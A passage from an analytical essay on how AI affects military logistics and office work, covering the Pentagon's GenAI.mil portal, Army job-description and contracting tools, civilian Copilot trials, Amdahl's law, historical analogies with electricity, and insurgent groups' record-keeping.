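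In October 2025, Reuters reported a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that resembles the American ones. They said their system, built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. At that pace, the planners would assess a scenario about every 17 seconds, which is hardly enough time for careful work. There is no good public evidence of how much time AI has saved a working Chinese supply headquarters.

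Ukraine has had the strongest reasons to adopt whatever works. Its best-known supply software is DOT-Chain, an online system through which units order food and, since 2025, drones. It is more like an online shop than an AI planner. Gallitelli observes that Ukraine and Russia are racing to improve AI on the battlefield, mainly to find targets and analyse the fighting faster. Ukraine's choices are some evidence against the view that armies gain most from AI in logistics. But a force that still uses paper orders can improve its supply a great deal with ordinary software before turning to AI, and any AI used in supply offices would attract less publicity than drones.

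### False data and predictable routes

An enemy could also turn these tools against their users. In DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026), Reed warned that adversaries might use AI to manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". People often call this *data poisoning*, though strictly the term means corrupting the data a model learns from. To mislead a planning tool, an enemy may only need to falsify the data it uses for a particular plan.

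The change could be small. In the earlier example with three ships, a two-day error in one arrival date made the solver produce a worse plan.

Reed said the command was building a "secure, authoritative data layer", which would presumably give its tools a single protected source of data. He also proposed cargo-tracking sensors and blockchain, a linked record that reveals whether someone has altered an earlier entry. According to GovCIO Media's *DLA CIO*, Roberts of the Defense Logistics Agency relies on multifactor authentication and a "zero-trust" network, which keeps checking every user and device after login. The agency's contracts also require suppliers to meet security standards.

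These defences mainly keep intruders out and reveal tampering. They help less when false data arrive through a normal channel. Merchant ships, for example, broadcast their own positions and can broadcast false ones, which a blockchain would then preserve unaltered. Planners also need to check important facts against an independent source, such as a satellite image or a call to the port. These checks are more urgent with a shared data layer, because one false entry can cause errors in every tool that uses it.

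A force's own members can also file false reports. Gallitelli writes that American units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors, who used the body count to measure progress. A supply officer who expects the software to cut every request has a similar reason to ask for too much.

Reed also worried that an enemy could use AI to study regular deliveries and predict the next one. He called lean supply systems, built for precise deliveries in a safe environment, a "self-induced vulnerability". Some AI advocates in his own military want more of that precision. *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* (Aguirre, 2026), an article by a US Army captain, lists just-in-time delivery and smaller stockpiles among the benefits of AI forecasting, although it also warns of attacks on ports and supply databases.

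Reed wants AI to randomise routes, which makes deliveries harder to ambush but slower. Suppose a round trip takes six hours by the short road and eight by the long one. If drivers choose between them at random with equal chances, the average trip takes seven hours and a fleet delivers about 14 percent less. An enemy who can watch only one road will miss half the convoys. A dispatcher could choose between two roads by flipping a coin, but an AI program can balance delay against danger across hundreds of routes if its data on both are accurate.

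## AI in military offices

Most military paperwork is for tasks other than moving cargo, such as recording who is on leave, justifying purchases and reporting to headquarters. Since December 2025, the Pentagon has offered a general AI portal for this work, GenAI.mil, to its roughly three million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors.

Users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, can chat with a model, ask questions about uploaded files, search the web and run longer research tasks, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data.

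The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude. But Anthropic insisted on contract terms that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted no limits beyond the law. The disagreement over these two uses also kept Claude out of military offices.

Officials have given several counts of GenAI.mil's users:

| Date in 2026 | Reported use |
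|---|---|
| May | 1.3 million users |
| 12 June | 1.5 million people "using AI every day" |
| 22 September | 1.7 million have used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day |
| 24 September | More than 2 million users in one week |

The June figure comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Michael probably meant everyone who had ever used the portal, because three months later another official counted only half a million daily users (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). The latest count, in Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026), is higher than the total reported two days earlier. That total may have been out of date, since Fortune (2026) had already reported 1.7 million users at the start of September.

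Many of these people use the portal very little. AFCEA's Google-sponsored article *GenAI.mil* cites 77 million prompts from 1.3 million users in the first half-year, an average of 59 each, or about two a week. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told every member of the department to log in immediately in his launch message, so the number of users partly reflects compliance with that order.

### Rewriting job descriptions

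Every federal civilian job needs a written description. A manager lists the duties, and a personnel specialist called a classifier compares them with official standards to choose a job title, an occupational group and a pay level. OPM, the US government's personnel office, counts 609 standards and more than 150 pay levels.

FedScoop reported that OPM trained a model on thousands of existing job descriptions and used it to draft new ones that follow the standards. Hiring managers then check the drafts. In *Modernizing Department of Defense Civilian Human Resources*, Crosby, Thompson and colleagues at RAND called drafting job descriptions one of the most immediately promising uses of AI in defence personnel work, although their evidence was a literature review and six interviews.

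The US Army has used a language model to update its descriptions in bulk. Its officials have published two quite different accounts of the saving:

| | Spring 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| Work by hand | 10 minutes each, or 50,000 hours | 45 people for 30 days |
| Work with AI | One week | 3 people for less than two weeks |

The larger figures come from an Army technology official in Defense One's *The Army has rolled out a generative AI workspace* (2025). They also appear in the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025), an article the Army had the AI platform write as a demonstration. Both articles give the saving as 5.7 years, which assumes someone working day and night. At 2,080 working hours a year, the 50,000 hours saved is 24 staff-years. The ten minutes is also the time a person needs to *review* a description, and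 writing one from scratch would take longer.

The smaller figures come from the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, in SIGNAL Media's *Army's New AI/LLM Tools Boost Productivity* (2025). The two accounts may describe different jobs, or somebody may have added or dropped a zero by mistake. If Garciga's 30 days were eight-hour working days, the old method would have taken 10,800 hours, or about 22 minutes per description. Three people working ten such days would spend 240 hours, or 29 seconds per description.

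Nobody can compare a list of duties with a federal pay standard in 29 seconds, so the three people must have skimmed most of the drafts or checked only some of them. In 167 hours, they could have spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 randomly chosen drafts. They would then have had a good estimate of the error rate, but they wouldn't have known which of the other 29,000 drafts were wrong.

Errors could use up much of the time saved. If 2 percent of 300,000 job descriptions set the wrong pay level, and each error took four hours to appeal and correct, the corrections would take 24,000 hours, almost half the saving.

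The computing also costs money. In DefenseScoop's *Army CIO reining in AI use cases to prevent excess costs*, Garciga said reviewing all the Army's position descriptions had used several of a cloud company's processors for eight hours. He also said people often used AI for something "we could just do in a spreadsheet with one math problem".

### Contracts and reports

Before the Army can ask companies for bids, its staff have to write a package of documents explaining what it wants to buy and how the purchase complies with the law. A package can run to hundreds of repetitive pages. If a unit decides it needs 450 generators instead of 400, someone has to change the number in the description of the work, the cost estimate and the delivery schedule. A contradiction between these documents can confuse bidders or give a losing company grounds for a protest.

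The Army is testing AI tools that carry such changes through the whole package, after which contracting staff check the result. Christ (2026), in *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery*, reported that the tools can cut the work from weeks to hours. By then the Army had used one of them for only two contract awards, and users still had to download the finished files and move them into the contract system by hand. According to McCreary and Stock (2026), in *Army Contracting Enterprise Leaders Chart the Way Forward*, the Army also plans a larger system, with a target of saving at least 40 percent of the time per contract.

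Some contracting offices have built their own tools on GenAI.mil. At Fort Hood in Texas, a contracting brigade has used three since April 2026, according to DVIDS (2026), the Pentagon's media service. One helps with market research reports, another drafts statements of the work a contractor must do, and the third reviews those statements. The reviewing tool may catch a missing clause, but a contract specialist who knows the unit's needs still has to read the statement.

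Michael said that preparing an annual report to Congress takes five hours instead of 200 when staff load the relevant papers into GenAI.mil and ask for a draft. He did not say which report he meant or how anyone had measured the time. The saving is plausible if staff used to spend most of the 200 hours collecting text from last year's report and other offices, but less so if they spent them getting the figures right or getting those offices to agree.

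Garciga also estimated that sorting through a new Army regulation now takes an average of 35 days, down from "up to 120". This compares an average with a maximum, so the typical saving must be smaller than it sounds.

### Ukraine's Army+ app

Ukraine reformed its military paperwork under much more pressure, mostly with ordinary software. A Ukrainian soldier who wants leave, financial help or a transfer must submit a formal request, called a *raport*, to a commander. Paper requests could be left in a drawer or lost, and soldiers had little proof of having sent them. In August 2024, the Ministry of Defence launched Army+, a phone app in which soldiers fill in a standard form, sign it electronically and follow its progress.

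The app needs a database, a way to verify identity and rules for sending each form to the right officer, none of which requires AI. The commander still decides whether to approve a request. A language model could help a soldier word an unusual one, but the soldier gains more from a record that the commander received it.

Ukrainian military purchasing changed in a similar way. In January 2023, journalists revealed that the defense ministry had agreed to pay 17 hryvnias per egg for soldiers' food, when eggs cost about 7 in Kyiv shops. The ministry blamed a clerical error. An AI model could have flagged the price, but so could anyone who saw the price list. Ukraine later required more disclosure of the prices of non-weapon supplies, and a new state agency began buying them through Prozorro, the country's online bidding system.

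A military that still does its office work on paper may have to digitise its records before an AI model is much use to it.

### Trials in civilian offices

Armed forces have published few controlled measurements of office AI, so the best evidence comes from civilians. Several trials tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook:

| Trial | Participants | Time saved |
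|---|---|---|
| UK government, three months | More than 20,000 civil servants | 26 minutes a day |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions, six months | 3,549 staff | 19 minutes a day |
| UK Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 staff | Small savings, no evidence of higher productivity |
| Dillon and colleagues | More than 6,000 workers in sixty organisations | Documents finished 12% faster, less time on email |

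The 26-minute figure from the first trial, announced in the UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, came from users' own estimates. People are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without help. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* reports that a separate British trial of coding assistants found a saving of 56 minutes a day, and that the trial's evaluators warned that users might have been too optimistic.

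The pensions department's trial was more careful. Its evaluation, DWP (2026), surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a comparison group, and compared them statistically. The largest savings were in searching for information and drafting emails, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*. But the user survey covers fewer than half of the participants, and those who liked the tool may have been more willing to answer. The trial also focused on staff in central offices rather than those who deal with the public (Markson, 2026, *Copilot trial*).

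The business department found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. According to Civil Service World's *Copilot*, the department's evaluators reported that written tasks went faster, but scheduling and making images took longer. Some users did tasks only because they had the tool. Colleagues without Copilot told the evaluators they had not noticed any improvement. But 19 minutes is only 4 percent of an eight-hour day, and few people would notice a colleague getting 4 percent more done, so the result is compatible with either a small gain or none.

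The study by Dillon and colleagues, which *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) summarises, has the strongest method of the four. The researchers gave Copilot to workers at random and measured activity from software logs, so the results don't depend on what users believed. However, they didn't measure the quality of the documents.

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed Korean workers and found a similar saving, with generative AI reducing working time by 3.8 percent, or about 18 minutes in an eight-hour day. But the time people saved was almost uncorrelated with any change in their output. Workers mostly took the saved time as leisure on the job.

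These results probably apply fairly well to a headquarters or a personnel office, where people also write emails and summarise documents. They apply less well to a unit in the field, or to classified work, which staff cannot put on an unclassified portal. American military personnel also change jobs every two or three years, so they may lose the habits and custom tools that made a model useful in their last post. But the British trials ran in late 2024 and early 2025, and current models are much better. A tool that can prepare a whole contract package may save far more than one that tidies emails.

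### From minutes to staff-years

In staff-years, these savings equal the number of users times the minutes each saves per day, divided by the minutes in a working day. In the British government, 20,000 people saving 26 minutes a day came to 1,130 staff-years, according to Workplace Journal (2025).

The same calculation for GenAI.mil, with a working day of 480 minutes, gives:

| Minutes saved per day | 500,000 daily users | All 1.7 million users |
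|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20,000 staff-years | 67,000 staff-years |
| 26 | 27,000 staff-years | 92,000 staff-years |

The column for daily users is more realistic, because someone who writes two prompts a week is unlikely to save 19 minutes a day. As a rough check, if each of the 77 million prompts in the first half-year saved ten minutes, the total would be about 12.8 million hours, or the work of 12,000 people over that period. Use has grown since then, so the saving could be 20,000 staff-years annually, equal to the work of about 2 percent of the million or so people in the Pentagon's support functions.

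The Mack Institute's estimate is far higher, at 682 million hours a year (about 328,000 staff-years), a 17 percent gain. The institute sorted 1.9 million military and civilian workers into five groups and assigned each group a percentage gain based on civilian experiments. About two thirds of the total comes from assuming that 849,000 administrators and professionals would become 25.1 percent more productive in everything they do. But experimenters usually test tasks that suit the tool, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that such experiments often lack realism.

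The estimate also includes a 6.5 percent gain, or 31 minutes a day each, for 825,000 people in "field-based operational work". That is more than British civil servants reported saving at their desks. In one of the experiments behind the estimate, doctors took longer over their cases with GPT-4, which the institute treated as a temporary effect of learning the tool. The estimate is better read as a projection of what might happen if models helped with nearly all military work.

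Even the lower totals may be too high, because they count the time that users save and leave out extra work that arises elsewhere, such as checking. Suppose a model saves 40 minutes on a draft, and reading it carefully takes 15. If one draft in twenty contains a mistake that wastes three hours of somebody else's time, that adds an average of nine minutes per draft. The net saving is 16 minutes, but a user who skips the reading and never hears about the mistake will report 40.

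The totals also count every minute saved as equally useful. A clerk who spends half as long on a slide deck that nobody needed has saved time, but the office would have saved more by cancelling the deck. People also write more when writing takes less time. By Michael's figures, 40 reports now take as many staff hours as one did before.

Managers may want those 40 reports. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), which surveyed public employees in several countries, warns that rising expectations from senior managers can absorb the time that a tool saves. More reports also take more time to read. If 50 people each spend 15 minutes on a report that took five hours to write, they spend 12.5 hours reading it, and the writer's estimate of the time saved by the tool doesn't include those hours.

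## Why saved staff time may not become fighting power

The time that office tools save is spread across many workers. If 25 clerks each save 19 minutes a day, they save about one working day in total, but none of them is freed to join an infantry battalion. To turn the saving into a rifleman, the military has to abolish a post and retrain the person who held it. Many of the clerks are civilians or contractors, so abolishing their posts would save money rather than free soldiers.

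Faster office work could also let a force move or fight sooner. How much sooner depends on how long everything else takes.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. Amdahl's law, the formula for this effect, applies to any job whose steps follow one another:

*S* = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

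Here *S* is how many times faster the whole job becomes, *p* is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a deployment takes 180 days, and planning takes the first 20. Nobody can load a ship until the plan is finished, so planning is on the *critical path*, the chain of steps whose total length determines how soon an operation can be ready. Planning's share of the total time, *p*, is 20/180, or one ninth.

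| Speed of planning (*s*) | Days of planning | Days in total | Speed-up of the deployment (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 20 | 180 | 1 |
| 2 times faster | 10 | 170 | 1.06 |
| 10 times faster | 2 | 162 | 1.11 |
| 100 times faster | 0.2 | 160.2 | 1.12 |
| Instant | 0 | 160 | 1.125 |

The first tenfold improvement saves 18 days and the second saves less than two. Faster planning can never save more than 20.

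Faster planning does not let an operation start sooner if the ships take longer to get ready than the plan. If crews can start at once and need 20 days to get the ships ready, a plan finished on day 2 cannot be carried out for another 18 days.

The formula assumes that the staff writes the same plan as before, only faster. A better plan could also shorten the other 160 days. If it shortened them by an eighth, it would save 20 days, as much as cutting planning time to zero. A staff with fast software might therefore do better to spend the full 20 days on planning and use the extra time to compare schedules than to finish early.

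### When replanning is the limit

Once the fighting starts, planning can become the slowest step. Suppose the enemy makes the current plan useless every 48 hours, for example by closing a road. If the staff needs 36 hours to write, approve and send out a new plan, the force has a valid plan for only 12 hours in every 48.

| Hours to replan | Hours with a valid plan, out of 48 | Share of the time |
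|---|---|---|
| 48 or more | 0 | 0% |
| 36 | 12 | 25% |
| 12 | 36 | 75% |
| 2 | 46 | 96% |

Replanning in 12 hours instead of 36 triples the time for which the force has a valid plan, without a single extra truck.

But a language model may speed up only part of the 36 hours. If drafting takes six hours and approval takes 30, instant drafting raises the share only from 25 to 38 percent. Russian officers similarly lost time in 2022 asking the General Staff what to do.

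Speeding up one office can also just move the backlog to the next one. An article in War on the Rocks on automating staff work warns that teams that depend on each other can fall out of sync if some become much faster than others. If a planning team drafts 20 orders a day but the legal adviser can review only eight, the headquarters still issues eight a day, and the other 12 are left waiting for review.

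Commanders can shorten the approval step by trusting the software more, but they then risk what War on the Rocks (2026) calls the "triage trap". In its example, aircraft have minutes of fuel left and an AI system highlights one building. The commander may judge that option well but never learn that the system filtered out a better one. A supply staff with a few hours can ask for several different plans, but a force that needs to replan as fast as possible may not have that time.

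### Data and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, divide a decision into parts. *Prediction* means filling in missing information from data, and *judgment* means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. They argue that AI makes prediction cheaper, and that this makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. In an earlier essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, sorted military tasks on this basis:

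| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Machines have the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

This classification is supported by examples rather than measurements, and logistics may not stay in the favourable category during war. A peacetime supply office has years of similar orders to learn from, but in the Gulf deployment one division arrived with more equipment than its list showed.

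The aims may also become less clear. A shipping program can minimise lateness only after somebody has decided how much worse late ammunition is than late tents. If two divisions both need the last 200 trucks, who should get them depends on which attack matters more to the campaign, which the supply data do not include.

In a later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) argued that automation works best where rules, standard forms and shared expectations already govern a task. He therefore found logistics, personnel, recruitment and medicine more promising than combat, but thought that staff work requires constant judgment. He expected AI to create additional work because people have to repair each system, negotiate access to its data and settle disagreements between the offices that use it. He also noted that machine learning works best when what it has learned about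 does not change quickly. AI may therefore become less effective if it speeds up war.

Lindsay described the AI of 2023 as automated prediction. Models that write and run whole programs now do much more than predict, so his view of what machines can do is partly out of date. His point about judgment holds up better, because a commander still has to decide who gets the trucks.

### The example of electricity

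In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) expect AI to change armed forces broadly but slowly. They treat it as a *general-purpose technology*, which keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and depends on other inventions and new ways of working for most of its benefits. Their main example is electricity. Factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. In the United States, the big gains came in the 1920s, about four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb, when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory.

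Ding and Dafoe found similar delays in armed forces:

| Use of electricity | First military version | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914, though coverage was patchy |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–1918 | 1938, in the German air force |
| Electric firing of naval guns in Britain | Early 1870s | 1914, in about half the battle fleet |

The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

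Many people at the time expected electricity to produce terrible weapons, such as rays that could kill whole armies, but its early benefits came mostly from communications, searchlights and better control of guns. Ding and Dafoe credit Prussia's rapid mobilisation and victory in 1870 partly to its efficient telegraph service. This example shows that staff work can contribute to a victory and that some effects of electricity came early.

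They argue that a country needs a strong civilian industry to benefit fully. Before the First World War, the Russian army trained scientists, bought equipment and tried to build up a domestic electrical industry. But the country still depended on foreign suppliers, and the war cut off its imports. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Germans learned its marching orders from its radio messages and took 100,000 Russian prisoners.

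Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines, which needed a smaller group of specialists. Ding and Dafoe take this as evidence that Russia's general backwardness does not explain the difference in electrical equipment. This is only one comparison, though, and Britain had more reason to invest in radio because it had a worldwide navy to coordinate.

The dates also depend on the examples chosen. Ding and Dafoe's example of electric firing in armies is the minigun, a motor-driven machine gun of the 1950s, which is weak evidence of how quickly armies adopted electricity in general.

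They estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its gestation period, counted from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, could last until around the 2050s. They allow that adoption may be faster now than it was in electricity's time. The Pentagon's AI portal had 1.7 million users within ten months, whereas the US Navy took fifteen years to adopt radio. But many of those users seem to be using the new tool to do their old work in the old way, like the factory owners who replaced only the steam engine.

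### The cost of reorganising

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, explains the spread of military innovations by what they cost and how much an organisation has to change to use them. He gives the example of the aircraft carrier in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The British navy invented it in 1918 but at first wanted its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields, which changed naval warfare far more.

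Staff software costs much less than an aircraft carrier, so reorganising to use it is probably harder than paying for it. A program that drafts an order in minutes helps little if five offices still have to sign the order, and removing a required signature takes power away from the officer who gives it.

Users also need training. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a podcast interview, Horowitz described research with Lauren Kahn on how far people trust algorithms. People who knew nothing about AI tended to trust it too little, those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and those who knew more judged it more accurately. A short course for every staff officer might therefore do some harm if it stops at the stage where people are most likely to trust AI too much.

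Paul Scharre, who led the group that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made a similar argument about adoption in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the US defence budget, and that finding the best way to use a technology matters more than having it first.

War can force an organisation to change. Ruzic (2026) writes in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment, while Ukraine moves some civilian technology into combat within weeks, with developers working close to the units. His examples are mostly drones, and he doubts that a country at peace could reproduce these conditions.

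The economist Daniel Gross, in *Comment on Scharre*, also thinks that deep change may not come until there is a crisis. He suggests that the most valuable uses of AI may be in training, maintenance and supply, and that these could arrive well before large drone swarms. He relies partly on the claim that DART repaid DARPA's AI research, which is weak evidence. His stronger point is that supply and maintenance already use large resources, and a modest improvement there does not require a new way of fighting.

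### Rulers who fear their own armies

Some governments do not want their armies to be well organised. *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) examines how armies promote officers, train, arrange command and manage information. A ruler who fears a coup may promote loyal officers over able ones, restrict large exercises, divide the command and keep units from sharing information. These practices make a coup harder, but they also make it harder to fight a foreign army. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) uses these practices to explain why some states with enough money, people and technology still fail to build competent armies.

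Iraq is the most useful case because its army changed under the same ruler. According to War on the Rocks, Iraq had organized its army by 1980 to prevent a coup and could not win the war it started with Iran. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge, 2013) found that the army fought much better in the later years of that war, after Saddam Hussein came to see the threats differently and changed his policies. According to the abstract, as reproduced on the blog Book and Sword, the same factors help explain the army's poor performance in 1991 and 2003. The abstract says the findings are meant to develop a theory rather than test one.

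Better software would not remove a ruler's motive for keeping the army weak. A planning system that shows where every brigade's fuel is, and can schedule a move to the capital overnight, would be useful to coup plotters. The ruler might ban it, or let each commander see only his own units, which would make it much less useful for planning. AI could also help the ruler read officers' messages. A ruler who felt safer might allow better training, or might arrest more officers.

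### When both sides gain

Equal help gives both armies an *absolute* gain, but only a *relative* gain, an improvement compared with the enemy, changes the balance between them.

Armies rarely start from the same point, however. Suppose a tidy army wastes 5 percent of its deliveries and a messy one wastes 20 percent:

| | Useful deliveries before | Useful deliveries after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
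| Tidy army, removes all its waste | 95% | 100% | 5% |
| Messy army, removes all its waste | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| Messy army, removes half its waste | 80% | 90% | 12.5% |
| Messy army, removes a tenth of its waste | 80% | 82% | 2.5% |

The messy army gains more by removing just over a fifth of its waste than the tidy army gains by removing all of its own. This favours the less organised side if it can use the software, but the causes of its waste, such as corruption, poor training or fear of a coup, may also prevent that. Horowitz asks of any new system, "What was doing the job before, and how good was it?" The answer indicates only how much an army could gain, and its actual gain depends on how well it adopts the system.

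Researchers disagree about how far AI will narrow the gap between strong and weak armies. Horowitz thought in 2018 that it could spread quickly and narrow the gap if military AI stays close to commercial AI, but that the leaders could also keep their advantage, for example because of the cost of computing. Ding and Dafoe expect the gap to narrow less, because buying a technology such as electricity or AI is easier than putting it to use across a whole army. Horowitz's first scenario seems more plausible for ordinary office tools, since almost any force can use a commercial model, but Ding and Dafoe may be right about planning systems that need clean databases and in-house engineers.

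Equal gains can also matter because the two sides have different jobs. Removing waste let Vershinin's Russian army go 27 miles further from its depots. A defender fighting beside its own depots would get little from the same improvement, so equal help with supply may favour the side that has further to go. Some technologies also change a war even when both sides have them. Horowitz notes that machine guns helped attackers when only one side had them, but when both sides had them, they and barbed wire contributed to the stalemate of the First World War.

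### Whether better AI removes the obstacles

The best reply to these arguments is that AI can help fix the problems that slow its own adoption, which past technologies could not do (a dynamo could not rewire a factory). An AI model can write the program that connects two databases, and it can find contradictions between a unit's equipment list and its repair records. It can also help with many steps at once, which raises *p* in Amdahl's law. If AI cuts planning in the 180-day deployment from 20 days to two and also cuts the other 160 days by a tenth, the total falls to 146 days, compared with 162 from faster planning alone.

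The evidence from 2026 is strongest on writing software. The US transport command's wartime apps would have been hard to write so quickly a few years earlier, though its programmers had well-connected data and the war made people more willing to cooperate.

Connecting new software to old systems still looks slow and expensive, as with the US Army's contracting tools and the Marine Corps agreement with DEFCON AI. A model can write much of the connecting code and may help with the security paperwork, but an official has to accept the risk of connecting the systems.

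There is less evidence about cleaning data. No published trial seems to have measured how well a model can correct a military supply database during a war. A model should do well when the right answer is elsewhere in the records, for instance when a ship's list and the port's list give different numbers for the same container. But it cannot add trucks that nobody recorded until somebody counts or photographs them.

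## Armed groups and the limits set by organisation

For an army, the main drawback of keeping good records is the time it takes. An armed group in hiding also faces danger, because anyone who captures its records can learn who its members are and where its money goes. But the group's leaders need records to control those members. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro examined this trade-off between control and security in *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013).

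Members of such groups often have different aims from their leaders. Some steal, and some prefer more violence than the leaders think is politically useful. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) opens with a quarrel inside al-Qaeda in the late 1990s. The military commander scolded an explosives expert who had received 75,000 rupees for his family's plane tickets, booked them for 40,000 rupees, kept the rest and never gave the accountant the voucher.

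Thieving middlemen are hard for leaders to catch because operations often fail through bad luck. Suppose honest middlemen complete 60 percent of their tasks and thieving ones 30 percent, and a leader at first thinks a new man is equally likely to be either. After one failure, the chance that he is a thief is 64 percent. After seven failures in ten tasks it is 86 percent, but the leader can work that out only if somebody remembers how all ten went. Leaders are also often killed or arrested, and anything they have not written down or told others is then lost.

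A small group can't dismiss everyone who fails, since it has few candidates and each new recruit might be an informer. In Shapiro and Siegel's mathematical model, a leader has only two middlemen, one better than the other, and each decides how much of his budget to steal. The leader can discourage theft by threatening to use the worse middleman for a while after a failure. But the leader will be tempted to forgive the better one early, so the threat works only if both sides can remember past events. The model helps explain why groups keep records and why they keep employing people they know to be bad at the job.

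### Expense forms in secret organisations

To find out how common such paperwork is, Shapiro and Siegel read 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups from the 1880s onwards. Of these, 57 described serious trouble between leaders and members, and 25 mentioned record-keeping or other monitoring that put the group at risk. The second number is probably too low, because few people would mention expense forms in a memoir. Only eight of the memoirs came from jihadist groups.

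In 1986 French police found a cache of papers belonging to the Basque group ETA, and French and Spanish police used them for a series of damaging raids. A year later French police arrested one of ETA's top leaders, who was carrying a chart of the group's structure.

The article also studies 109 documents that coalition forces captured near Sinjar, in northern Iraq, in October 2007. They belonged to the Islamic State of Iraq, which had grown out of al-Qaeda in Iraq and later became the Islamic State. More than half were standard forms or followed a common format. Anyone who received money had to sign once for receiving it and again to show how he had spent it.

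The paperwork became more detailed over time. A financial report from late 2006 covered two months and put spending into broad categories, while one from early 2007 covered fifteen days and listed every payment. The leaders knew such detailed records were dangerous, and one memo required local managers to send in their information every week and keep none of it.

These papers may exaggerate how bureaucratic the group was, since units that write more down leave more for an enemy to find. Shapiro and Siegel also warn that military translators may have made the documents sound more like office memos than they did in Arabic.

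### The payroll of the Islamic State

Researchers at RAND studied larger collections of the same group's papers. *An economic analysis of the financial records of al-Qa'ida in Iraq* (2010) covered Anbar province in 2005 and 2006. It described a hierarchical organisation with tight control over its money, most of which came from crime. Attacks increased with the group's spending, though leaders may also have sent more money where they expected more fighting.

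Six years later, Johnston, Shapiro and colleagues (2016), in *Foundations of the Islamic State*, used more than 140 documents to build several sets of data:

| Records | What they covered |
|---|---|
| Members who entered Iraq in 2004–2005 | 499 people, 393 of them foreigners |
| Personnel lists from Ninewa province, 2007 and 2009 | 1,149 active members and 1,159 killed or captured |
| Salary payments in various places, 2005–2009 | 9,271 payments |

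Salaries were consistently the group's largest expense. Individual salaries were low, apparently to attract believers and put off people who only wanted the money. For a later period, Johnston and colleagues cite a 2015 BBC report of $65 a month for a local fighter, $43 more for a wife and $22 for each child, so a married man with three children would get $174. Paying these rates requires records of fighters' families, which are very useful to anyone hunting the fighters.

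The personnel lists contain about as many dead or captured members as active ones. The group also often moved people between fighting units and office jobs. With so much turnover, a new manager would have needed written records to do the job.

By 2008 the group had divided Iraq into sectors, but about 30 percent of them lacked the required administrators. This shortage is the best evidence in these studies that an armed group could benefit from general uplift. If a language model did the routine accounting, one trusted administrator might be able to manage two sectors. But the group was under heavy attack at the time, and software would not have protected its remaining administrators.

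The records also helped the group's enemies. A list captured in 2009 included the future leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi under an earlier alias. Johnston and colleagues recommended targeting the people who kept the files as well as the commanders. They argued that the practices that make a group well organised become weaknesses once it faces a competent military force that can enter its territory.

Until then, good organisation can make a group much stronger. In late 2016 investigators from Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, followed Iraqi forces into eastern Mosul. According to The Cipher Brief's *ISIS is producing weapons like an industrial state*, they found that the Islamic State ran its arms production centrally, with quality control, stock-keeping and output forecasts. Iraq Oil Report's *Islamic State made weapons in Mosul up to military standards* adds that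 the group had common standards across its territory and a robust supply chain for raw materials.

General uplift improves work such as stock-keeping and purchasing, which here directly supported weapons production. But the Islamic State had held Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, for more than two years, so it did not have to hide its workshops from the local police. It also had experienced managers. An investigator told DW that most of its commanders were former Iraqi military or intelligence officers. A model can supply a stock-control form to a group without such people, but replacing their years of running units together would be much harder.

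### Why some groups fight like armies

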